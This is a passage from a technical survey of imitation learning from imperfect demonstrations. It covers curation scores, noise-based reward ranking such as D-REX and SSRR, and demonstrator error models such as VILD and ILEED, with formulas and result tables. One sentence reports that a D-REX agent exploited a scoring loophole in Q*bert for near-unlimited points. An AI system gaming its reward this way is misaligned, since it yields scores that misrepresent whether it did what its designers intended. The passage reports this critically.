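In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared DemInf with their own method, which estimates how each demonstration affects a trained policy's success and so needs trial runs marked as successes or failures. On RoboMimic, the demonstrations DemInf selected had the highest human grades, but CUPID's selections produced policies that were as good or better. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, whereas Hejna and colleagues had found that filtering helped. The two groups trained different kinds of policy,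 which may explain the disagreement.

Two of Agia and colleagues' real-robot tasks show how predictability can be a misleading sign of quality. In one, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin, and the others picked it up and moved it. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. DemInf treated the more variable pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, and its policy kept sliding, while CUPID's policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. This is a harsh test, because sliding had worked when people recorded the demonstrations. In the other task, the robot had to pull out a book that sometimes had another book on top. DemInf preferred the less variable horizontal pull, which made the upper book fall, and it hardly improved on training with all the data.

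*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven other scores in a simple simulator on data with a deliberately repeated mistake, which none of the experiments above included. In 40% of the demonstrations, the robot dropped the object partway to its goal. Bedi measured how often each score ranked a clean demonstration above a faulty one, where chance is 50%. A smoothness score did so only 24% of the time, so it usually ranked the faulty one higher. The best score, which compared each demonstration's path with those of its nearest neighbours, reached 86%. Training on the demonstrations it selected raised the policy's success rate from 36% to 48%, compared with 63% for clean data alone. Bedi's explanation is that a repeated fault does not average out as random wobbles do. The study used three seeds, and Bedi chose the fault partly because it would be hard to detect from actions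 alone.

A score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In a second study, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi found that five scores separated clean from faulty demonstrations perfectly because the faulty ones ran to the time limit of 500 steps, while the clean ones ended at about 325. After Bedi cut every recording to the same length, the accuracy of these five scores fell to between 44% and 76%. The most accurate of all the scores was then at 80%, but it led to a policy that succeeded 13% of the time, while a score with 64% accuracy led to one that succeeded 90% of the time. The 64% score compared each demonstration with the average of known clean ones, so it depended on a trusted set. The policy's 90% success rate is also hard to explain, since the score kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations and only 16 of the 80 were clean.

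The score proposed in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) also depends on length. The paper assumes that good demonstrations are smooth, and it scores each one by the total power in the frequencies of the robot's movement. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that this total equals the squared number of steps times the average squared position of the robot's hand. Shuffling the positions would not change the total, so it cannot detect smoothness. On the nut task, ranking demonstrations by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by length, with a correlation of 0.999.

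Preferring short demonstrations is a reasonable rule, since skilled operators tend to be quicker. On the nut task, Xu and colleagues found that training on the shortest half of 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. None of the selections they tested was significantly better than using all the data, though they did not test DemInf. Keeping the shortest three quarters at first appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%, when they reported the best checkpoint of each training run, with 50 trials per checkpoint. When they used the final checkpoint, 200 trials and a new evaluation seed, the same selection scored 79.5% and the full dataset scored 80.5%.

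## Assuming that added noise makes behaviour worse

Scores calculated from recordings compare recorded behaviour only with other recorded behaviour, so they can rate a consistent error as skill. A learner that can act in the environment can instead produce worse behaviour deliberately. It copies the demonstrator and makes the copy act at random some of the time. It can then rank the results without human input by assuming that more randomness means worse performance.

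### From demonstrations to rankings

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, built the method D-REX on this idea. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose several noise levels η between 0 and 1. At level η, the policy takes a random action with probability η at each step, and the clone's action otherwise.
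3. Run the policy several times at each level and record the trajectories, called rollouts.
4. For every two rollouts from different levels, label the one with less noise as better.
5. Fit a reward function to these labels with T-REX's ranking loss, then train a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used ten demonstrations, five noise levels and 20 rollouts per level, which gave 4,000 labelled pairs without a human judge. For simulated robots, they started from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps.

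The fitted reward depends on what changes as the noise rises. The reward function penalises falling if falls become more common, and it can leave out any feature that is equally common at every noise level. The new policy can go beyond the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second without noise and more slowly with it. The fitted reward will favour speed, and the new policy may reach 2 metres per second. This is an extrapolation, since no rollout was that fast.

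D-REX trains one clone on all the demonstrations without sorting them, so the clone blends the behaviour of good and bad demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises D-REX for assuming that the demonstrations are homogeneous, and for keeping the reward function fixed while the new policy explores states outside the reward function's training data.

### What the noise has to do

D-REX needs the clone to be better than a purely random policy, and it needs performance to fall steadily as noise moves the clone towards random behaviour. Brown and colleagues call these assumptions weak and support them with a simplified proof. Suppose each state has one right action out of |*A*|, and the clone picks it with the same probability β everywhere. The probability of a wrong action at noise level η is then

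$$(1-\beta)+\eta\Big(\beta-\frac{1}{|A|}\Big).$$

Noise causes more mistakes only if β is above 1/|*A*|, which means that the clone picks the right action more often than chance. With four actions, full noise raises the mistake rate of a clone that is right 60% of the time from 40% to 75%. If the clone is right only 10% of the time, full noise lowers its mistake rate from 90% to 75%, and D-REX labels the worse behaviour as better. Brown and colleagues assume that |*A*| is large, which makes 1/|*A*| negligible, so this condition is easy to miss.

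A clone of the three demonstrators who chose action A 90%, 70% and 60% of the time chooses A more often than a random policy does. D-REX therefore rates A as good, as does Kim and colleagues' method with a random baseline. Both ratings are wrong if A is the tempting shortcut that damages the equipment.

The proof also counts mistakes without considering how serious each one is, and it treats states as independent. To account for compounding errors, Brown and colleagues use a known result for cloned policies, which bounds the noisy clone's shortfall from the optimal policy over *T* steps by $T^2(1-\beta(1-\eta))$. This upper bound rises with noise, but that does not prove that the shortfall itself rises.

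The assumption therefore rests mainly on experiments. Brown and colleagues added noise to clones on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and the average return fell almost steadily to the level of a random policy. The clones came from demonstrations that were clearly better than random, so the experiment did not test the case where noise helps.

Very small amounts of noise helped in most of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone without noise may never do so. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level at 0.02 when they generated rankings for Atari. On the robots, they discarded pairs of rollouts whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because such pairs made reward learning less stable.

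### What it takes to surpass the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. They write the fitted reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. In slightly different notation from theirs, the new policy is sure to have a higher true return than the demonstrations' average if

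$$J^*-J_{\mathcal D}\;>\;\Delta_\Phi+\frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the average return of the demonstrations, $J_{\mathcal D}$, falls below the best possible return, $J^*$. $\Delta_\Phi$ is the largest difference, across features, between the discounted totals that the new policy and the optimal policy collect. It is small if the reinforcement learning works well on an accurate reward. $e_{\max}$ is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state. Dividing by 1−γ adds this error up over an episode, and the factor of 2 covers the case where the errors raise one policy's estimated return and lower the other's.

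Suppose γ is 0.99, $\Delta_\Phi$ is 1 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. The right side is then 3. If the best possible return is 95, the condition holds for a demonstrator who averages 90 but not for one who averages 93. If the largest reward error is 0.1 instead, the demonstrator's average has to be more than 21 below the best possible return.

A poor demonstrator is easier to beat by this measure, but may also produce a poor clone and a less accurate reward, which makes the right side larger. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since a fitted reward that is exactly half the true one counts as badly wrong even though it leads to the same best policy. A user with only recordings cannot check any of the terms, because they all depend on the true reward or the optimal policy.

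### Why seven comparisons could be enough

Rankings help by reducing the error in the reward. Let *w* be the feature weights and $\Phi_\tau$ the discounted total of each feature over trajectory τ. If $\tau_j$ is truly better than $\tau_i$, the true weights satisfy

$$w\cdot(\Phi_{\tau_j}-\Phi_{\tau_i})>0.$$

This half-space constraint cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. For example, suppose the features are distance travelled and damage done, and the better trajectory has 2 more units of distance and 1 more unit of damage. Then $2w_1+w_2>0$, so a unit of damage must be less than twice as bad as a unit of distance is good.

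If the constraints are random, each one removes about half of the wrong rewards that remain, so a fraction of $1/2^k$ is left after *k* constraints. Removing *x*% of them takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}.$$

For 99%, this gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, so seven comparisons are enough. Ten are enough for 99.9%. The proof assumes that every comparison is correct under the true reward, that wrong rewards are spread evenly over the possible comparisons, and that acceptable rewards are a tiny part of the space.

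Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample such random constraints in practice, and they use noise as a substitute. But noise-made rankings always compare one clone with a noisier version of itself. In a problem with a single state, the average behaviour at level η is a mixture of the clone's behaviour and random behaviour in the proportions 1−η and η. The difference between a less noisy level $\eta_j$ and a noisier level $\eta_i$ is

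$$(\eta_i-\eta_j)\,(\rho_{\text{clone}}-\rho_{\text{random}}).$$

Every pair of noise levels gives a positive multiple of the same difference, so all 4,000 comparisons impose the same constraint. Together they remove only the half of the possible rewards that the first comparison removes by itself.

With many states, the constraints vary more because a random action changes which states come next, but they still show only how one policy deteriorates. If noise makes a robot both slower and less steady, it may be impossible to tell from the rankings whether speed or steadiness matters. Comparing a fast, unsteady robot with a slow, steady one would show this, but D-REX has no way to label that comparison.

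A wrong label is worse than a redundant one because it can rule out the true reward. But in the earlier T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues found that reward learning on the one-legged Hopper robot tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. Kim and colleagues proved that, even with correct rankings, there are datasets on which a ranking method's error stays above some fixed size while the error limit for their own feasible set is as small as one likes. They note that D-REX's theory guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's but does not guarantee that the method recovers the right rewards.

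### D-REX on nine tasks

Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents. The D-REX scores below come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true reward. The last column gives scores, for the Atari games only, of an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step and learned nothing from the demonstrations.

| Task | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
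|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL scored higher there, at 2,700. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, so its score is not evidence that it learned what the demonstrator intended. In Pong, D-REX did worse than the clone it started from and lost its worst game by 21 points.

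Brown and colleagues included the constant reward because their fitted rewards were always positive on Atari, and such rewards might simply encourage long games. Agents trained with the constant reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so success in those games is weak evidence for the rankings, although D-REX scored higher in all three. Enduro and Seaquest provide stronger evidence. A player can do nothing indefinitely in these games, so agents learned almost nothing from the constant reward, while D-REX learned to play.

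To supplement D-REX's noise-based ranking, Brown and colleagues added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. They concede that ranking inaction last adds some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in a very risky task.

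### How much worse the noise makes things

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that rankings discard the size of the gaps between noise levels. Take three rollouts with predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least to most noise. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the part of the ranking loss that depends on $r_2$ is

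$$\log\big(1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{\,r_3-r_2}\big),$$

which is smallest when $r_2$ is halfway between the other two. This is true whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise should barely affect the return.

The example exaggerates the problem, because the theorem assumes the learner can choose each return freely. In practice, one reward function has to produce all three returns from the states visited. A rollout with 1% noise usually passes through almost the same states as one without noise, so their predicted returns will be similar. But the objection still applies when performance drops sharply over a narrow range of noise levels, since the ranking loss doesn't indicate where the drop occurs.

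To see how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and on five simulated robots. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted the results closely:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0.$$

Here *c* sets the height of the drop, $x_0$ its position, *k* its steepness and $y_0$ the vertical offset. With *c* = 1,000, *k* = −20, $x_0$ = 0.2 and $y_0$ = 0, the return is 982 without noise, 881 at 10% noise, 500 at 20% and 2 at 50%. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% lowers the return by 381 points, while raising it from 50% to 60% lowers it by about 2.

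The sigmoid had an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. Some of this advantage comes from the sigmoid's flexibility, since it has four adjustable numbers and the Atari tests used only five noise levels. The robot tests are better evidence because they used 20 levels. Both sets of tests used agents trained to perform well, and the performance of a poor demonstrator's clone may fall differently as noise is added.

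Chen and colleagues' own method, SSRR, learns the curve in three phases:

1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function, produces an initial policy and an initial reward from the demonstrations. The learner runs the policy at different noise levels and scores each rollout with the initial reward.
2. The learner fits a sigmoid to these scores, as a function of the noise level.
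3. It trains a new reward function $R_\theta$ so that the total reward of each rollout matches the curve, then trains a new policy on it.

The loss in the third phase is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\eta_\tau)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\eta_\tau$ is the noise level of rollout τ. The initial reward comes from imitating poor demonstrations, so its scores for single rollouts may be far off. The sigmoid smooths them and keeps only the overall shape of the decline.

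SSRR allows the curve to rise or fall, because *k* can be positive or negative. But AIRL favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrations, so the initial reward will usually give noisy rollouts lower scores. If all the demonstrators share a bad habit, SSRR is therefore likely to treat departures from it as a decline in quality, as D-REX does.

The initial reward also has to work on noisy rollouts, which may reach states that were rare in AIRL's training. Chen and colleagues' variant, Noisy-AIRL, adds up to 25% noise to the learner's actions during training and reweights the samples to correct for it. They then compared SSRR and D-REX on the same three sources of rollouts. The table gives the correlation between the fitted reward and the true one, averaged over five datasets.

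| Robot | Cloned policy: D-REX / SSRR | AIRL: D-REX / SSRR | Noisy-AIRL: D-REX / SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 / 0.883 | 0.895 / 0.917 | 0.860 / 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 / −0.050 | 0.797 / 0.813 | 0.880 / 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 / 0.649 | 0.335 / 0.615 | 0.199 / 0.970 |

SSRR outperformed D-REX in every comparison except Hopper with cloned rollouts, where both failed. But much of the improvement on Hopper came from better rollouts, since D-REX gained almost as much from them. SSRR had a large advantage with the same data only on Ant.

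Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends an episode when Hopper or Ant falls over. With the rule on, any positive constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward, because longer episodes earn higher returns. D-REX's original success on Hopper may therefore come partly from learning to stay upright. Brown and colleagues' constant-reward test would have shown this, but they did not run it on the robots.

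Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. The best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For both methods, Chen and colleagues fitted five rewards and trained the policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward.

Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human demonstrations. On successful strokes, the ball went back 32% faster than in the demonstrations and dropped more sharply, a sign of more spin. The robot returned 75% of balls, compared with 20% for AIRL alone. They could not use the same kind of noise on the arm as on the simulated robots, so they added smooth disturbances to its joint speeds and confirmed that the strokes got worse.

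Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also train on the size of the gap, but for a different problem. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, they disturb a robot's recorded actions and train a scorer to judge how well the actions match the video, with larger target gaps for more obvious disturbances. This is safer than using noise to rank quality, because changing the actions makes them match the original video less well almost by definition, but does not always make them worse.

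### Mistakes that random noise does not make

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) later identified two weaknesses in SSRR's use of noise. One is that the effect of a random action depends on when it happens. If a robot is idle for the first two seconds, noise during that time does little harm, but the same noise during a difficult manoeuvre can ruin the attempt. Two rollouts with the same noise level can therefore differ greatly in quality.

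Random noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards does worse. Since full noise is the lowest point on the curve, the learner has no examples of running backwards and has to extrapolate the reward for it.

Their alternative, S3RR, trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions. One version gives AIRL fewer demonstrations, another uses smaller neural networks, and another penalises large network weights more heavily. The results varied:

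| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation / policy score | Ant: correlation / policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 / 573 | 0.941 / 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 / 4,968 | 0.816 / 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 / 8,022 | 0.741 / 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 / 2,853 | 0.970 / 3,944 |

In the S3RR tests, the best demonstration on Ant scored 1,559. All three versions of S3RR produced policies that scored lower, even though one had a reward correlation of 0.941. A high correlation over recorded trajectories does not guarantee a useful reward, because reinforcement learning can take the new policy to states where the reward is wrong.

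S3RR still relies on an assumption about what makes behaviour worse, and that assumption can fail too. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL performed well with weight penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10, so ranking the policies by penalty put some of them in the wrong order. They suggest that no single way of degrading a policy is likely to suit every task.

Researchers working on robot arms have since begun to design failures individually. *DenseReward* (2026) uses simulated attempts in which the robot collides with something, misses its grasp, drops the object or moves jerkily. It also includes a case in which the robot collides, recovers and completes the task, and the reward falls and then rises. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) replays successful demonstrations with disturbances at chosen stages, and labels each attempt by the milestones it reaches in the simulator,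 such as a secure grasp. These labels don't depend on the amount of noise, so they remain correct when a disturbance does no harm. But someone has to know the stages of the task and the likely failures. *Position* (2026), a call for more public data on bad robot behaviour, argues that synthetic failures should supplement real ones because simulators miss complex dynamics and rare cases.

### Tasks where noise does little harm

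*Imitating the Imperfect* also objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. Results in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) give this some support, although that paper examines noise for exploration, not ranking. A robot policy succeeded in 81% of attempts without noise. With noise of a fixed scale, it succeeded in 79% at strength 0.125, 77% at 0.25, 79% at 1 and 55% at 2. Only the strongest noise clearly made the policy worse, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

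Small differences in the average also make the labels for individual pairs unreliable. Suppose attempts are independent, and consider only pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. If the success rates are 81% with less noise and 79% with more, the label that prefers the less noisy attempt is correct in about 53% of these pairs. With rates of 81% and 55%, it is correct in about 78%, but the remaining 22% is still a higher error rate than T-REX tolerated on Hopper. A return that records partial progress may give better labels than plain success or failure.

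In some tasks, good behaviour includes some randomness. A robot that must find a hole by touch before inserting a peg needs to vary its search, and *SI-Diff* (2026) deliberately adds randomness to the search actions its policy learns from. A clone that always searches along the same line might keep missing the hole, and moderate noise could help it.

Whether noise helps or harms can also depend on when it is added. In *PROF*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write reward functions as code, then choose among them without running the robot. Half of each reward function's score is the share of 10,000 noisy copies of an expert's trajectory that receive a lower return than the original. Sun and colleagues add the noise directly to the recorded numbers but leave the last transition unchanged, because noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse. On nine simulated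 locomotion datasets, the same learning algorithm scored a total of 725 with the chosen rewards and 692 with the true rewards. This is only indirect evidence for the noise assumption, since the other half of each reward function's score compares the expert with the rest of the dataset. The method also needs one trustworthy trajectory.

On long tasks, the clone may fail before anyone adds noise. For *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing capture the flag with simulated boats. The people won 47 of their 50 games, but an ordinary clone of their low-level actions won only 2 of 100. Adding noise can hardly make such a policy worse, even though the demonstrators were good. A clone trained on the players' higher-level choices, such as "attack" or "guard", won 99 of 100.

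Crowley and colleagues ranked noisy games from this better clone by noise level, as D-REX does. Because they considered the assumption imperfect, they discarded every pair in which the game with less noise had a lower score or a worse result. The remaining labels are more reliable, but this filtering reintroduces oracle supervision because someone has to supply the scores and results.

Crowley and colleagues also had the learner compare whole games, and they required the reward to be lower at the end of a lost game than at the start. D-REX compares short snippets, and on Atari it requires the snippet with less noise to start no earlier than the other. That requirement favours rewards that rise over time, which suits a task with steady progress but not a game in which a team can lose ground. The new reward followed captures by both teams, while D-REX's fluctuated without clearly showing who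 was ahead. Crowley and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the new reward, and the boats that played on the Charles River in Boston used the cloned policy.

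## Assuming a form for demonstrators' errors

D-REX and its successors generate bad behaviour and learn from the contrast, although the demonstrations usually contain some bad behaviour already. A learner that knew what form people's mistakes take could use what each demonstrator did to infer what a perfect one would have done. Poiani and colleagues limit how much return a demonstrator may lose through errors, without assuming what form the errors take. Error models instead assume a form and estimate the size of each person's errors.

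### Boltzmann rationality

The oldest of these models is Boltzmann rationality. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, cite its use in economics in 1959, by Duncan Luce, and later in psychology. It gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is again the return from taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means less noise.

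Under this model, people rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0. With β = 1, their probabilities are 73%, 27% and about 1 in 30,000. With β = 0.1, they are 44%, 40% and 16%. The model suits a person who knows roughly what each action is worth and sometimes slips, but not a novice who often takes a dangerous action without knowing it is dangerous.

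Only the product of β and the values affects behaviour, so halving β and doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. β therefore measures skill only in comparison with someone who has the same goal. The three demonstrators who chose action A over action B 90%, 70% and 60% of the time have log-odds of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If β cannot be negative, A must be the better action and the first demonstrator is 5.4 times as precise as the third, but the data do not show how much better A is.

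### Knowing who gave each demonstration

The learner can make this comparison only if the data identify who made each recording. If equal amounts of data from the three demonstrators are pooled without that information, the learner has only the overall share of A choices, 73%.

Researchers who collect labels from crowds have used this kind of information for decades. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each annotator's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator errs. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

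A simple case shows why this works. Three annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. If annotator *i* is right with probability $(1+e_i)/2$, then annotators *i* and *j* agree with probability $(1+e_ie_j)/2$. Suppose the first agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, while the second and third agree 62% of the time. The products $e_ie_j$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

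$$e_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

The first annotator has $e_1=0.8$ and is right 90% of the time, and the others are right 80% and 70%. The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit the agreement rates equally well, so inversion is possible here too. Researchers usually exclude it by assuming that annotators do better than chance.

Demonstrations are harder to compare than labels. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) point out that two demonstrators may never visit the same state, whereas a researcher can show every annotator the same picture. Each action also affects which states come next, and the best policy may be a mixture of actions, with no single right one.

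### VILD: the right action plus Gaussian noise

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, designed their method, VILD, for continuous actions such as the torque on a joint. They assume that every demonstrator intends an optimal action *a* but executes a noisy version of it, *u*:

$$u\sim\mathcal N(a,\,C_k).$$

The covariance $C_k$ measures the size of demonstrator *k*'s noise, so a small $C_k$ means high expertise. The learner must be told which recordings come from the same demonstrator, but not which demonstrators are good. If the demonstrators aren't identified, it can treat each recording as coming from a different person.

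The simplest approach would fit the policy and the noise levels by supervised learning. Tangkaratt and colleagues tried this, and it suffered from the same compounding errors as behavioural cloning. VILD therefore infers a reward function *r* and trains its policy on that. A network *q* guesses what action the demonstrator intended, and its ideal guess is

$$q(a|s,u,k)\;\propto\;e^{r(s,a)}\,\mathcal N(u\,|\,a,C_k).$$

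The learner guesses the demonstrator's noise-free action by weighing the recorded action against the actions the current reward favours. Suppose the reward favours an action of 0, with $e^{r}$ shaped like a bell curve of standard deviation 0.2, and the recorded action is 1. If the demonstrator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the guess is centred on 0.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the guess is centred on 0.04, so the recorded action has little effect.

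Leaving out a term that is tiny in practice, the training objective is

$$\max_{r,\,C,\,q}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t\mathbb E_q\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\tfrac12(u_t-a_t)^{\!\top}C_k^{-1}(u_t-a_t)\big]+H(q)\Big]-\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

Training raises the reward for actions that the demonstrators seem to have intended and lowers it for actions the learner takes. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to get high reward while staying as random as possible. Because a very large $C_k$ would make every squared error negligible, Tangkaratt and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac12\log|C_k|$ per step. With one-dimensional actions, the best estimate of $C_k$ is then the average squared difference between the recorded action and the inferred one.

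VILD also samples demonstrators with low estimated noise more often when it updates the reward. It partly corrects for this uneven sampling, but the correction never raises a demonstrator's weight, so noisy demonstrators still have less influence. The experiments used ten demonstrators with noise levels from 0.01 to 1. If VILD estimated those levels exactly, the least noisy demonstrator would account for about two thirds of the data's influence on the reward, and the seven noisiest together for about 2%.

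An earlier version of the paper, *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), gives the returns on four simulated robots. In each cell, the first number is for noise of constant size, and the second is for noise that grows over time and with the size of the action, as researchers have observed in human movement. The rival methods, including GAIL, treat all demonstrations as equally good.

| Robot | VILD | VILD without the resampling | Best rival | Optimal policy |
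|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,559 / 4,394 | 1,848 / 1,159 | 1,244 / 2,664 | 4,624 |
| Ant | 3,719 / 3,396 | 1,426 / 1,072 | 1,417 / 1,357 | 4,349 |
| Walker2d | 3,470 / 3,115 | 2,132 / 1,244 | 1,795 / 1,041 | 4,963 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 / 4,600 | 4,840 / 3,610 | 4,274 / 4,212 | 5,093 |

Much of VILD's advantage came from the resampling. Without it, VILD did only slightly better than the best competing method on Ant with constant noise, and worse on three of the four robots when the noise grew. VILD did not need a majority of good demonstrators. On Ant with constant noise, only three of the ten had a return above 600. VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, although its noise estimates were less accurate for the worst of them.

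The published paper adds two harder tests. In a simulated moon landing, Tangkaratt and colleagues created poor demonstrators by disturbing the parameters of an optimal policy, so the errors were no longer Gaussian noise around the right action. VILD still beat GAIL and estimated less noise for the best demonstrators than for the worst. The second test used about 5,000 state-action pairs from crowdsourced demonstrations with a simulated robot arm. VILD did better than most of the other methods, but one that learns a separate behaviour for each of several settings did about as well when Tangkaratt and colleagues used its best setting.

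The assumption is weakest when a demonstrator is consistently wrong, and none of these tests includes such a demonstrator. Suppose the right action in some state is 0. One demonstrator always acts close to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two others act around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With equal data from each, a maximum-likelihood fit of the Gaussian model picks the centre that minimises the product of the three estimated variances. Centred on 0, the product is about 25 × 1 × 1 = 25. Centred on 5, it is 0.01 × 26 × 26, or about 6.8. The fit therefore takes 5 as the right action and identifies the consistently wrong demonstrator as the expert. Adding another demonstrator who acts around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would leave the first product at about 25 but raise the second to about 176, reversing the result.

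### ILEED: expertise that depends on the state

VILD gives each demonstrator one noise level for the whole task, but people are often good at one part of a task and bad at another. ILEED, the method of Beliaev and colleagues, describes each state *s* by a list of numbers $f(s)$, which represents the skills needed there. Another list, $\omega_i$, represents how good demonstrator *i* is at each skill. The expertise level is

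$$e_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),$$

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When there are finitely many actions, the demonstrator follows a blend of the optimal policy and a uniformly random choice:

$$\pi_i(a|s)=e_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)+\frac{1-e_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

For continuous actions, ILEED widens the optimal policy's distribution by dividing its variance by the expertise level $e_i(s)$. It fits the policy, the state descriptions and the skills together by maximum likelihood, using only the demonstrations. Fixing every expertise level at 1 turns the method into behavioural cloning.

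Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the method with two demonstrators who have different strengths. In one state, the optimal policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first demonstrator follows this policy exactly, while the second, whose expertise there is about 0.14, chooses the same actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In another state the roles are reversed. Behavioural cloning averages the two demonstrators and takes the best action 60% of the time in both states. ILEED can recover the optimal policy in both, because a single policy with a separate set of skills for each demonstrator fits the data better than an average does.

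### Two policies that fit the same choices

The fit does not always have a unique answer. The three demonstrators who chose A 90%, 70% and 60% of the time are equally compatible with a perfect policy that always chooses A and with a policy that chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%.

| Frequency of A | Expertise if the policy always chooses A | Expertise if the policy chooses A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
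| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

For the second demonstrator, the first explanation gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the other gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Any policy that chooses A between 90% and 100% of the time fits equally well, so more data from this state would not show which is correct. The learner can recover the order of the demonstrators and the ratios between their levels, but not the levels themselves.

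A learner can avoid the extra mistakes by always taking the policy's most likely action, which is A under all of these explanations. This is harmless when only one action is right, but a robot that has to vary its movements to find a hole by touch would lose that variation.

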